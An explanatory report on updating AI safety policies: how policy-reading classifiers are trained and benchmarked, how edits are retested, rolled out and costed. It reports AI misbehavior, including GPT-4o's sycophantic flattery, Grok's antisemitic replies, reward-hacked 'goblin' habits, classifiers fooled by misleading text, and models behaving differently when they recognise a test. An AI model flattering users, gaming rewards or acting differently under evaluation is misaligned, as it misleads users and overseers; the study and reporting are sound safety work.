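The second limit is that the model is slow and needs a lot of computation, so it is hard to run on everything a platform handles. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. This can delay the effect of an edit, because if a new rule covers a subject the classifiers don't recognize, the relevant content may not reach the model that reads the rule.

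### Why a model has to learn to follow a policy

The gpt-oss models could already read a policy, but the versions OpenAI trained to do this were right 11 to 14 percentage points more often in the test with several policies. To build Safety Reasoner, OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments.

This method also starts with human judgments, but it uses them to train the model to apply whatever policy it is given. These labels stay valid longer than ordinary ones because each is stored with the policy text used to judge the item. When the company revises its policy, an old label is still a correct example of how to apply the old text.

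Training on only one policy doesn't teach a model to apply whatever policy it is given. If every picture of a weapon in the training data is labeled unsafe, a model can learn to react to weapons and ignore the policy entirely. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that image classifiers trained on a fixed policy overfit it, fail on other policies and lose some of their general ability to follow instructions. The paper's test applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. None of the images are unsafe under the most permissive policy, but 59% are under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss.

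Several 2026 models learn from examples that pair the same item with policies requiring opposite verdicts. The item alone can't determine the answer, so the model has to use the policy text.

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He, Li and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of this kind for text, images and combinations of the two at the Chinese technology company Ant Group. They edited existing rules by widening their scope, adding exemptions or changing what counts as evidence, then relabelled the same content under each edited rule. They noticed that when the model began its response with "safe" or "unsafe", its later reasoning tended to justify that first word. They therefore rewarded the final verdict during reinforcement learning but left the first word out of the update, so that the model could learn to correct its first answer.

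*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to records of AI agents at work. One policy may allow an agent to send a document to an outside address while another forbids it. Some training examples keep the record fixed and change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. Others keep the policy fixed and change what the agent did. A third kind reorders or renumbers the rules without changing their meaning, which teaches the model when its verdict should stay the same.

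Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, put the pairing directly into the training penalty. For an image $x$, a policy $P_{\text{block}}$ that forbids it and a policy $P_{\text{allow}}$ that permits it, one term of the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(x,P_{\text{block}}) - s(x,P_{\text{allow}})\,]\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and $m$ is the lead that the first score should have over the second. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score both times and always pays the full penalty $m$. With $m = 1$, a model that scores a news photograph of a rifle at 2 under a ban on weapons has to score it at 1 or less under a policy that exempts journalism.

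This term mattered more than the extra training examples. Song and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9 after a first stage of training that randomly varied the order and labels of the rules. A second stage on matched pairs raised it to 76.9. Without the term that compares the pairs, the same second stage lowered F1 to 59.2.

### Results on unfamiliar policies

A revised policy is new to the model, so a useful test uses policies that were absent from its training. Song and colleagues held out 12 policies. Their model's F1 was 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0 on the held-out policies. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model with no special training for the task, scored 74.2 on the held-out policies.

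F1 may not show whether a model changes its verdict when it should, so the team also measured how often a model judged the same image correctly under both a policy that blocked it and one that allowed it. On unfamiliar policies, their model did so 70.4% of the time and Gemini 55.9%. Many older classifiers almost never did. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an average F1 of 59.2 across familiar and unfamiliar policies but got both verdicts right only 3.2% of the time. A version of the model that Piao and colleagues had designed to adapt to new policies scored 4.0%.

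Feng and colleagues also tested AdaGuard on DynaBench, a benchmark published with an earlier classifier called DynaGuard. Both classifiers judge by rules that the user supplies. DynaBench consists mainly of conversations, while the AdaGuard test is about agents. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
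| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

Each specialist beats the other on its own developers' test and does 13 to 16 points worse on the other's. GPT-5.2, a general model, scores between them on the first test and above both on the second. So a company can't assume that a specialist will score as well on the company's own policies as it does on published ones. Long policies seem to be less of a problem than unfamiliar ones. On policies with 51 to 100 rules, AdaGuard-8B was still right 88.4% of the time.

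The SingGuard test comes closest to a real revision because it separates new bans from new permissions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 500 examples of each kind for SingGuard and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general open model. SingGuard reasoned through the rules before answering.

| Content | Under the current rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unsafe | Forbidden by a new rule | 52.4 | 75.8 |
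| Normally safe | Allowed | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Normally safe | Forbidden by a new rule | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Normally unsafe | Allowed | 73.8 | 72.2 |

Training made SingGuard much better at enforcing new bans, with little effect on how it handled allowed content, but didn't help it apply new permissions. It still missed 43% of ordinary content that a new rule forbade, and it blocked 28% of content that looks unsafe but that the current rules allowed. If a company added a ban or a permission, the model would receive the new text immediately but follow it only some of the time.

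### Reading a new rule and training on it

An experiment in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets us directly compare how much a model gains from reading a new rule with how much more it gains from training on it. They extracted rules from 17 AI laws, drafts and guidelines in 13 language settings, and trained a classifier, BabelGuard, to judge content against them. They left a random 10% of the rules out of the first stage of training and added them in a second stage, along with about five examples for each older rule.

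The table shows F1 on content that concerns the omitted rules. The disguised requests hide a violation in professional or bureaucratic language, and the answers are deliberately borderline.

| BabelGuard-7B | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only, without the rule | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| First stage only, reading the rule | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| After the second stage, reading the rule | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

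Averaged over the three columns, F1 rises from 0.61 to 0.75 when the model reads the rule, and to 0.85 after it has also been trained on it. Reading alone therefore immediately gives a little under 60% of the total improvement. After the second stage, the scores on the older rules were almost identical to those on the new ones, so there is no sign that the update hurt performance on the older rules. A company could put a new rule into the prompt on the first day and train on it later.

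Results might be worse after a real policy revision than in this test, because the rules the team held back came from the same documents as the others, and the same procedure generated the test content for both. Zhao and colleagues consider handling entirely new regulatory systems an open problem.

They also gave the relevant rules to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which had not been trained on their data. Across the whole benchmark, it scored 0.85, 0.84 and 0.61 on the three kinds of content, close to BabelGuard except on plain requests. But it caught only 43% of requests that ended in text written to mislead a classifier, while BabelGuard caught 92%. A policy-reading classifier gets the policy and the suspicious content in the same input, so it has to treat the policy as instructions and the content only as evidence.

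### Deleting the rule that was broken

Most things that a policy forbids also look harmful, so a model can often reach the right verdict without consulting the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tests whether a model uses the policy by taking content that breaks it and deleting only the rules the content breaks, which changes the correct verdict to "safe". For example, if a policy bans malware and hate speech, deleting the malware rule means that a request for malware no longer breaks any rule, however harmful it may be.

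Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in 36%.

The low figure for DynaGuard suggests that it often enforces rules that are no longer in its policy. Li and colleagues conclude that specialist training has weakened an ability that ordinary models keep. That is possible, but they compared DynaGuard with Qwen3-4B, a model half its size, rather than with the model it was trained from. Qwen3-4B was also the worse classifier when given the full policy, with an F1 of 26.9% compared with 56.6% for DynaGuard. The comparison between Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning is cleaner because only the reasoning changed.

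The team also put the same rules in a different order, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed at about 77%. Classifiers that read a policy therefore have some of the same sensitivity to wording and layout as graders.

Reasoning doesn't always help, though. When Song and colleagues trained their image classifier to reason before giving a verdict, its average F1 was 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answered directly. Reasoning may matter most for a model that hasn't learned to compare policies. It also makes every request slower.

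Li and colleagues propose two remedies. They require their model to cite the number of the broken rule whenever it calls something unsafe, and they intend their training data never to repeat a list of rules. The deletion test gives a company that wants to lift a ban another reason to write an explicit permission instead of only removing the rule.

### Trained habits against a prompted policy

Assistants have stronger built-in tendencies than classifiers because their developers have trained them to treat certain content as acceptable or unacceptable. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) measured how far these tendencies persist despite a policy in the prompt. The researchers, who work at eBay, tested two open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They avoided closed models because the provider may add hidden instructions.

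To see how each model moderates by default, they first asked it to decide, without any policy, whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. They then put a looser or a stricter policy in the prompt and checked whether the decisions changed. Under the looser hate speech policy, for example, the model should remove only posts that explicitly dehumanize people because of traits such as race or religion, and allow posts that are merely crude or offensive.

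The main measure is the share of decisions that the model changed under the new policy. This share is calculated over all the posts the model had removed if the new policy is looser, or all the posts it had allowed if the new policy is stricter. The measure exaggerates resistance because some of those decisions were already right under the new policy. For example, Llama changed only 10.2% of its decisions under the stricter health policy, but many of the claims it kept allowing were true, which the stricter policy also allows.

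The researchers also give results by type of content, so readers can identify real conflicts. The table shows how often the prompt changed the model's decision when the new policy required a change.

| New policy | Model's earlier decision | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser on health | Removed partly true claims | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Stricter on health | Allowed partly true claims | 16.1% | 63.6% |
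| Stricter on health | Allowed false claims | 17.2% | 82.9% |
| Looser on hate speech | Removed offensive posts | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Stricter on hate speech | Allowed offensive posts | 87.5% | 100.0% |

In most rows the models usually follow the prompt, but not reliably. When the policy became looser, they still removed 13% to 33% of the posts they should have allowed. The last row is based on very few posts, only 13 for Mistral.

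The worst results are Llama's under the stricter health policy, where it left more than four in five wrong decisions unchanged. Habit may be only part of the explanation, because removing claims that lack medical support also requires knowledge of which claims those are. A small model that has learned a false claim as true will allow it under any policy. A clearer rule or more training in following rules would not supply the missing knowledge.

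Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 1,500 examples labelled according to each new policy. They report that this increased resistance in six of eight cases, but in at least one of the six, the model had improved. Under the stricter policy on hate speech, the share of decisions that Llama changed fell from 48.0% with the prompt alone to 21.3% after fine-tuning. But the breakdown implies that 99 of the 127 posts were neither hateful nor offensive, so Llama should have kept allowing them. It wrongly removed 37 of the 99 with the prompt alone and 5 after fine-tuning. Across all 127 posts, its decisions were right 68% of the time with the prompt alone and 91% after fine-tuning.

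This agrees with the BabelGuard results and with the first limit OpenAI states. Examples labelled under the new policy still improve accuracy beyond what the policy text alone provides.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about assistants. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow a prompt more closely. The tested models also only had to answer "remove" or "allow", while an assistant has to follow its policy in everything it writes. The PolicyAlign experiments used small models that wrote answers, and there too, putting the policy in the prompt worked less well than PolicyAlign's training on the same text.

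## Testing the model again after an edit

After editing a rule, a company has to check both whether the model follows it and whether the edit changed other answers. The rule applies to every prompt in its category, and retraining can extend its effect to prompts the rule doesn't mention. For a model that reads the policy in its prompt, changing the prompt can also affect answers on other subjects.

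### How far an edit can spread

OpenAI's models gradually began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions without those instructions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. Answers that mentioned goblins also ended up among the training examples for GPT-5.5.

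The malware revision could similarly affect answers to other requests. The new reward for safe alternatives applies only to requests the model must refuse, but the model might start adding unwanted suggestions to ordinary answers. A test that contains only malware requests would miss this.

Prompt edits can have side effects too. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating complaints from users, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The line, in combination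 with other prompt changes, had made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after releasing it.

### Three kinds of test case

A useful test set separates prompts into three groups: those where the model's behavior should change, those where it should stay the same, and those near the boundary the new rule creates.

| Kind of case | Example after the malware revision | What counts as a pass |
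|---|---|---|
| Should change | A request for working malware | A refusal with a safe alternative |
| Should stay the same | A question about how antivirus software works | A full answer, as before |
| Near the boundary | A request for a hidden keystroke recorder for the family computer | An alternative such as parental controls, with no part of the recorder |

The company should report the three results separately. Suppose a test has 100 prompts that should change, 850 that should not, and 50 near the boundary. If the retrained model reveals part of the malware in 10 of the boundary cases and handles everything else correctly, its overall score is 99%, but it fails a fifth of the boundary cases, where the edit is most dangerous.

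Prompts whose answers should not change need the least human work. The company can run the old and new models on the same prompts and have people read only the answers that differ in substance. These prompts should include neighboring subjects, such as hate speech, and distant ones, such as mathematics, because training can erase unrelated abilities. They should also include past failures. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing periods, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

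The set also needs tests for the opposite of the fault the company is trying to fix. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than in the previous Sonnet model. It also reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies (overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones), which a test for sycophancy alone would have missed.

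### Test answers go stale too

Like preference data, a test set contains judgments about which answers are right, and a policy revision can make those judgments wrong. If the answer key for a malware request still lists a bare refusal as correct, a model that has learned the new rule will fail that item.

The company can score both models with both keys to separate the effect of the new key from the effect of training. The table gives an invented result for 100 malware requests.

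| Model | Correct by the old key | Correct by the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95% | 4% |
| After retraining | 6% | 90% |

Under the current policy, the model's score improved from 4% to 90%. Comparing the new model's 90% with the old model's original 95% misleadingly suggests a small decline, because the 95% was measured under the previous policy.

When OpenAI announced early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec, it acknowledged that policy updates might explain some of the improvement. Its GPT-6 Astra card warns that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

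After a clause changes, people have to repeat the work of writing and checking the test prompts and rubrics that depend on it. Guo and Wolfe at OpenAI built their public test of the Model Spec from 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses. Each prompt has a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. Models helped write the material, but at least one researcher reviewed every prompt, and people also checked every rubric. The team then wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated each case where the rubric led to a different verdict.

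Evaluating the model still requires some of the human labelling that written rules avoid in training. Clauses in this test have fewer than three prompts each on average, so evaluating a single clause takes little labelling. Measuring small changes in behavior takes far more prompts, and so more labelling. Still, one criterion, such as "offers a safe alternative", can be used for every malware request, and people then have to check only a sample of the grader's verdicts.

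The grader in this test also reads the Model Spec, so editing one clause changes its prompt in all 596 cases. Since graders sometimes change their verdicts when only the wording changes, the company should have the grader rescore the old model's stored answers with the new text. If verdicts shift on unedited clauses, the cause is the grader, not the model. Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" with a grader's results, including the exact model version, the number of repeated runs and the date of the check.

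Developers can also generate new tests directly from the revised text. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a program that turns a published specification into test prompts and has language models judge the answers. The study used 2,360 prompts to compare 16 models from six companies. Developers can update such a test quickly, but a misreading of the specification can affect both the prompts and the judgments.

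### One grader for training and testing

A larger test doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake in training and testing. Suppose the grader counts a paragraph on the history of computer viruses as a safe alternative. Training rewards the model for writing such paragraphs, and the model then gets an almost perfect test score for following the new rule.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 evaluation could contain "correlated errors" of this kind. Their automatic test used prompts absent from training and turned the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts, but it kept the same grader and propositions as training. They therefore checked the grader against the gold set and used other judges as well.

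In one check, two other automatic tools judged the same answers to the WildChat requests. The table compares the percentage of answers they flagged with the percentage the grader flagged.

| Training | Rule-based grader | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 30.7 | 26.3 | 14.3 |
| With human safety data | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| With rule-based reward | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

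All three tools ranked the models in the same order but measured different amounts of improvement. The grader that supplied the reward showed rule-based training cutting unsafe answers by about 27 percentage points compared with training on helpfulness data alone. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, showed a cut of under 10 points. Llama Guard applies its own policy, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean the grader was wrong. OpenAI's moderation model is a weaker check because the team had also used it to select these requests and to filter the synthetic training answers.

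The strongest check was a blind human evaluation, in which researchers' labels put the model trained on the rule-based reward 5.4 points of F1 ahead of the one trained on human safety data. Its lead in the automatic test was 3.3 points. The two tests used different prompts, but the larger lead under human labels gives no sign that the automatic grader was biased toward the model it had helped to train.

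Blind evaluation prevents favoritism, but these evaluators belonged to the team that developed the rules and could share the same misunderstanding of them. The published human results cover only disallowed content and over-refusal, while the figures on refusal style all come from the grader. After the malware revision, the company needs to check the form of the refusal, so people would have to judge whether the alternatives are safe and useful.

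A related weakness of Guo and Wolfe's test is that its grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also got the highest score, two percentage points above the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The gap could be due to chance, but a grader may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Human checks on the rubrics reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

It also helps to have a separate model write some of the test prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had "attacker" models write jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which makes it harder for a model to pass by learning the patterns in one attacker's prompts.

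### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the current model fails on 1% of the prompts where nothing should change, and the company wants to notice if retraining raises this to 2%. The number of prompts needed for each version of the model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. With $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$, the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. With $z_\beta=0.84$, it has an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). The formula gives $7.85 \times 0.0295 / 0.0001$, or about 2,300 prompts per version. The company would expect about 23 failures from the old model and 46 from the new one.

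Other changes need very different numbers.

| Rise in failures | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 3% | About 770 |
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| From 10% to 11% | About 14,700 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

With 596 prompts and compliance near 90%, Guo and Wolfe's test can reliably detect an overall difference of about five percentage points. They call it a "low-resolution" view, and two or three prompts provide very little evidence about any single clause.

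The company can sometimes use fewer prompts by testing the old and new models on the same ones. If the new model fails wherever the old one did and also on another 1% of prompts, about 800 prompts are enough to detect the increase. Using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed if the two models' failures are unrelated.

An imperfect grader increases the number of prompts needed even more. Suppose it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the share of answers flagged rises from 2.9% to 3.8%, and the company needs about 6,500 prompts per version to detect the change.

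Testing many behaviors at once creates false alarms. If the company tests 30 behaviors at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%, assuming the tests are independent. If it tests 225 clauses, it should expect about 11 false alarms. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 behaviors, each test then needs about 4,700 prompts per version to keep 80% power. If every behavior needs its own prompts, the total is about 140,000 per version.

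One answer can be graded for several behaviors, such as offering an alternative and avoiding judgmental language, so the test needs fewer prompts but not fewer verdicts. A company can also run the smaller test for every behavior and repeat it with new prompts only where it found a problem. This removes most false alarms, but two rounds with 80% power each would confirm only 64% of real problems, so the second round should be larger.

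### A changed reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a failure of testing as well as of reward design. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had not changed that rule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger, and urged impulsive actions.

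OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good before the release, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results.

The A/B test was less independent than it looked because it had the shared-error problem too, with users in place of a grader. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. If users rate agreeable answers highly, the flattery that training has just encouraged will also score well on such a test.

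OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check how the rewards interacted. Still, the case is a good reason to test the complete reward after changing one part of it. Adding a rule or raising its weight also reduces the relative influence of every other signal, including those that enforce rules nobody meant to change. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

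### Changed instructions: Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

xAI blamed its instructions and said that the underlying language model had played no part. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation. Late on July 7, a change to code upstream of the chatbot added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI tested the lines by removing them and identified three that had caused the behavior. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation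 engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful posts in the same thread.

News reports support the view that instructions mattered but suggest a more complicated history. WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* describes another new line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI added this line to its public prompt on July 6 and removed it on the night of July 8, but xAI's list of three lines doesn't include it. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's answers seemed to have shifted to the right, which an outside programmer linked to a change in its system prompt. Since the changes overlapped, only xAI's own experiments separate their effects.

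Two of the three lines xAI blamed sound harmless on their own, so an editor reading them would have had little reason to test for antisemitism. They became dangerous when combined with hostile posts. xAI said it normally tests Grok's system prompt before a release, but this text arrived through a code update. A company therefore needs to test the complete prompt that reaches the model, whichever team or program added to it. After deleting the instructions, xAI ran a regression test by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies.

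In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a research post from the institute GovAI, Chan points out that xAI's August 2025 risk framework still described no measures against unauthorized changes to the system prompt. Chan suggests a company could use hardware-signed proof to let outsiders verify that the prompt in use matches the published one.

### How developers retest in 2026

In Guo and Wolfe's test, the grader scores every answer five times on a seven-point scale, and an answer counts as compliant only if its median score is 6 or 7. The prompts describe everyday situations and don't try to trick the model, so OpenAI uses other tests for jailbreaks and agentic tasks.

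The GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, shows some of the choices and problems involved in such testing. OpenAI built its main safety set from difficult production conversations, focusing on cases that its existing models had not handled ideally. This makes improvements easier to detect, but the set's failure rates don't describe ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. It also corrected some health results after finding that it had misconfigured the test, which shows that a surprising score may result from a fault in the test rather than in the model.

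Anthropic relies heavily on automated audits, in which one model talks to the model under test and tries to draw out bad behavior, and another judges the transcript. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes about 2,300 sessions per model, based on roughly 1,150 scenarios and scored on about 30 behaviors. Running the same scenarios on each release can reveal a decline. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse.

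*Constitutional Adherence* describes a version of the audit that tests how well a model follows Claude's constitution. The investigator works from 40 areas where the constitution's guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do, and creates situations where the two conflict. The judge scores the result from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. This design is good for testing an edited rule because a model can't pass just by being sensible. After the malware revision, for example, the test would show whether the model had learned to do more than simply refuse, which would be the sensible default.

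A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audit. In 43% of transcripts, they found evidence linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If the model follows a new rule more carefully when it suspects a test, the audit will overstate compliance.

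Chan notes that readers often can't tell from published results whether a developer has tested a particular behavior in its specification, and proposes that system cards either give a result or explain why there isn't one. But Chan warns that pressure to show compliance could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones.

### Staged release and rollback

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If 2,300 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, or 1,300 failures in a million similar requests. Companies therefore release changes in stages, so a fault reaches few people before someone notices it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required alignment tests before internal use and began with a period of restricted access for staff. After the GPT-4o case, the company planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give early feedback.

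Anthropic tightened its process after the Claude Code incident and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also continues to measure the effect of individual lines. For changes that might make the model less capable, it said it would add a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which a change runs for a while before rolling out further.

If a release goes wrong, a company can restore a prompt faster than a model. A prompt is text that the company sends with each request, but to restore a model, the company has to load the old weights onto all the servers that run it while they continue to handle traffic. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty GPT-4o update on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that it had to act. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, and this took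 about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

Restoring an old model also removes everything else that came with the update. The GPT-4o update included work on memory and more recent data. A company that wants to keep such improvements and remove only one reward has to train the model again.

A prompt can serve as a temporary patch. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company added an instruction against them in Codex, its programming tool. The habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

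Developers can undo a bad edit quickly, but only after someone has noticed the fault and found its cause. Claude Code's length limit stayed in place for four days and Grok's outdated instructions for 16 hours, although deleting a few lines of text fixed both.

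## The full cost of an edit and of new human comparisons

Editing a written rule instead of collecting new human comparisons can make feedback far cheaper, but the total cost of revising a policy may barely change. With either method, the company has to decide what the new policy should be, train the model and test it again.

### Two accounts

| Step | New human comparisons | Edited rules |
|---|---|---|
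| Decide the policy | Shared | Shared |
| Write it down | Instructions for raters | Criteria and grader prompts |
| Prepare the judges | Train the raters | Label a gold set and tune the grader |
| Obtain judgments | Pay for comparisons | Pay for grader requests |
| Check them | Audit samples, replace faulty labels | Check the grader against people's labels |
| Build the reward | Train a new reward model | Refit the weights |
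| Train and retest the model | Shared | Shared |

Let $H$ be the costs that only the human route has, $E$ the costs that only the editing route has, and $S$ the shared costs. The totals are

$$T_{\text{human}} = S + H, \qquad T_{\text{edit}} = S + E$$

and the saving as a share of the human route's total is

$$\frac{T_{\text{human}} - T_{\text{edit}}}{T_{\text{human}}} = \frac{H - E}{H + S}$$

With $H = 100$, $E = 10$ and $S = 200$, feedback costs 90% less, but the whole revision costs only 30% less (210 instead of 300). A larger $S$ would make this percentage smaller, because the amount saved would still be 90.

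| Shared cost $S$ | Saving on the whole revision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 200 | 30% |
| 900 | 9% |

The share also rises if several revisions use the same training run. Suppose that training makes up 160 of the 200 in shared costs, and that deciding and testing cost 40 for each revision. With $n$ revisions in one run, the saving is

$$\frac{n(H-E)}{n(H+40)+160}$$

The saving is 30% for one revision, 50% for four and 58% for ten, and it can never exceed 64%. But raters can work on several new rules at once, with one round of training and one new reward model. If that cuts the human costs of four revisions from 400 to 250, the saving falls from 50% to 37%.

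A company that has never used a grader must also build the system. If building it costs $F$, the system pays for itself after $F/(H-E)$ revisions, or five if $F$ is 450. Lambert estimates that developing a new post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final few training runs, so $F$ can be large.

### How many human judgments each route needs

Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand for their rule-based reward. For the human baseline, raters scored four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. That comes to roughly 27,000 ratings, though the paper doesn't state a total.

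The ratio of 52 to 1 exaggerates the difference in work, because each of the 518 answers needed several judgments. Between 13 and 18 propositions count toward the reward, depending on the type of response. If the researchers labelled only those, they made about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments, and the ratio is closer to 3.5 to 1. But each rating took more effort than a yes-or-no judgment. The raters generated the answers themselves and tried again if the scores were too similar. They had already spent several months labelling similar prompts, and this kind of work needs weekly audits to find gaps in the instructions.

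On the editing route, a revision takes much less work than the initial setup. If the company rewords one proposition about hard refusals, it has to recheck at most 132 gold answers, with one question each. Collecting new ratings for all 2,959 prompts that call for a hard refusal would take about 11,800 ratings.

Mu and colleagues trained a model on human data cut to 518 answers. The table compares it with two other models of the same size, which helps show whether rules make better use of human labels.

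| Safety feedback | Answers labelled by people | F1 | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, reduced | 518 | 81.5 | 1.2% |
| Human ratings, full set | About 27,000 | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 518 | 94.1 | 76.7% |

With the same number of labelled answers, the rule-based reward did 12.6 points better than human ratings. Using the full set of human ratings closed only a third of that gap, but it raised the share of well-styled refusals from almost zero to 94%. The extra ratings evidently improved the style of the model's refusals much more than its decisions about when to refuse.

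The runs used the same number of labelled answers but different amounts of total effort. The rule-based run also used thousands of synthetic answers and a large grader. Different people labelled the two sets of 518. The full human set is the version the team had already repaired.

### Current prices

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for a label from GPT-4o. Digital Divide Data, which sells annotation, quotes from well under a dollar to several dollars for a general comparison, and substantially more for legal, medical or financial judgments.

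11,800 new ratings would cost about $12,000 at $1 each, or $30,000 at $10 per prompt. A company may not be able to buy so few. Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor that runs six weeks and costs about $500,000.

The price of a grader request depends on the model. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from OpenAI's price list for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Cached input is text that the provider has stored from an earlier request.

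| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
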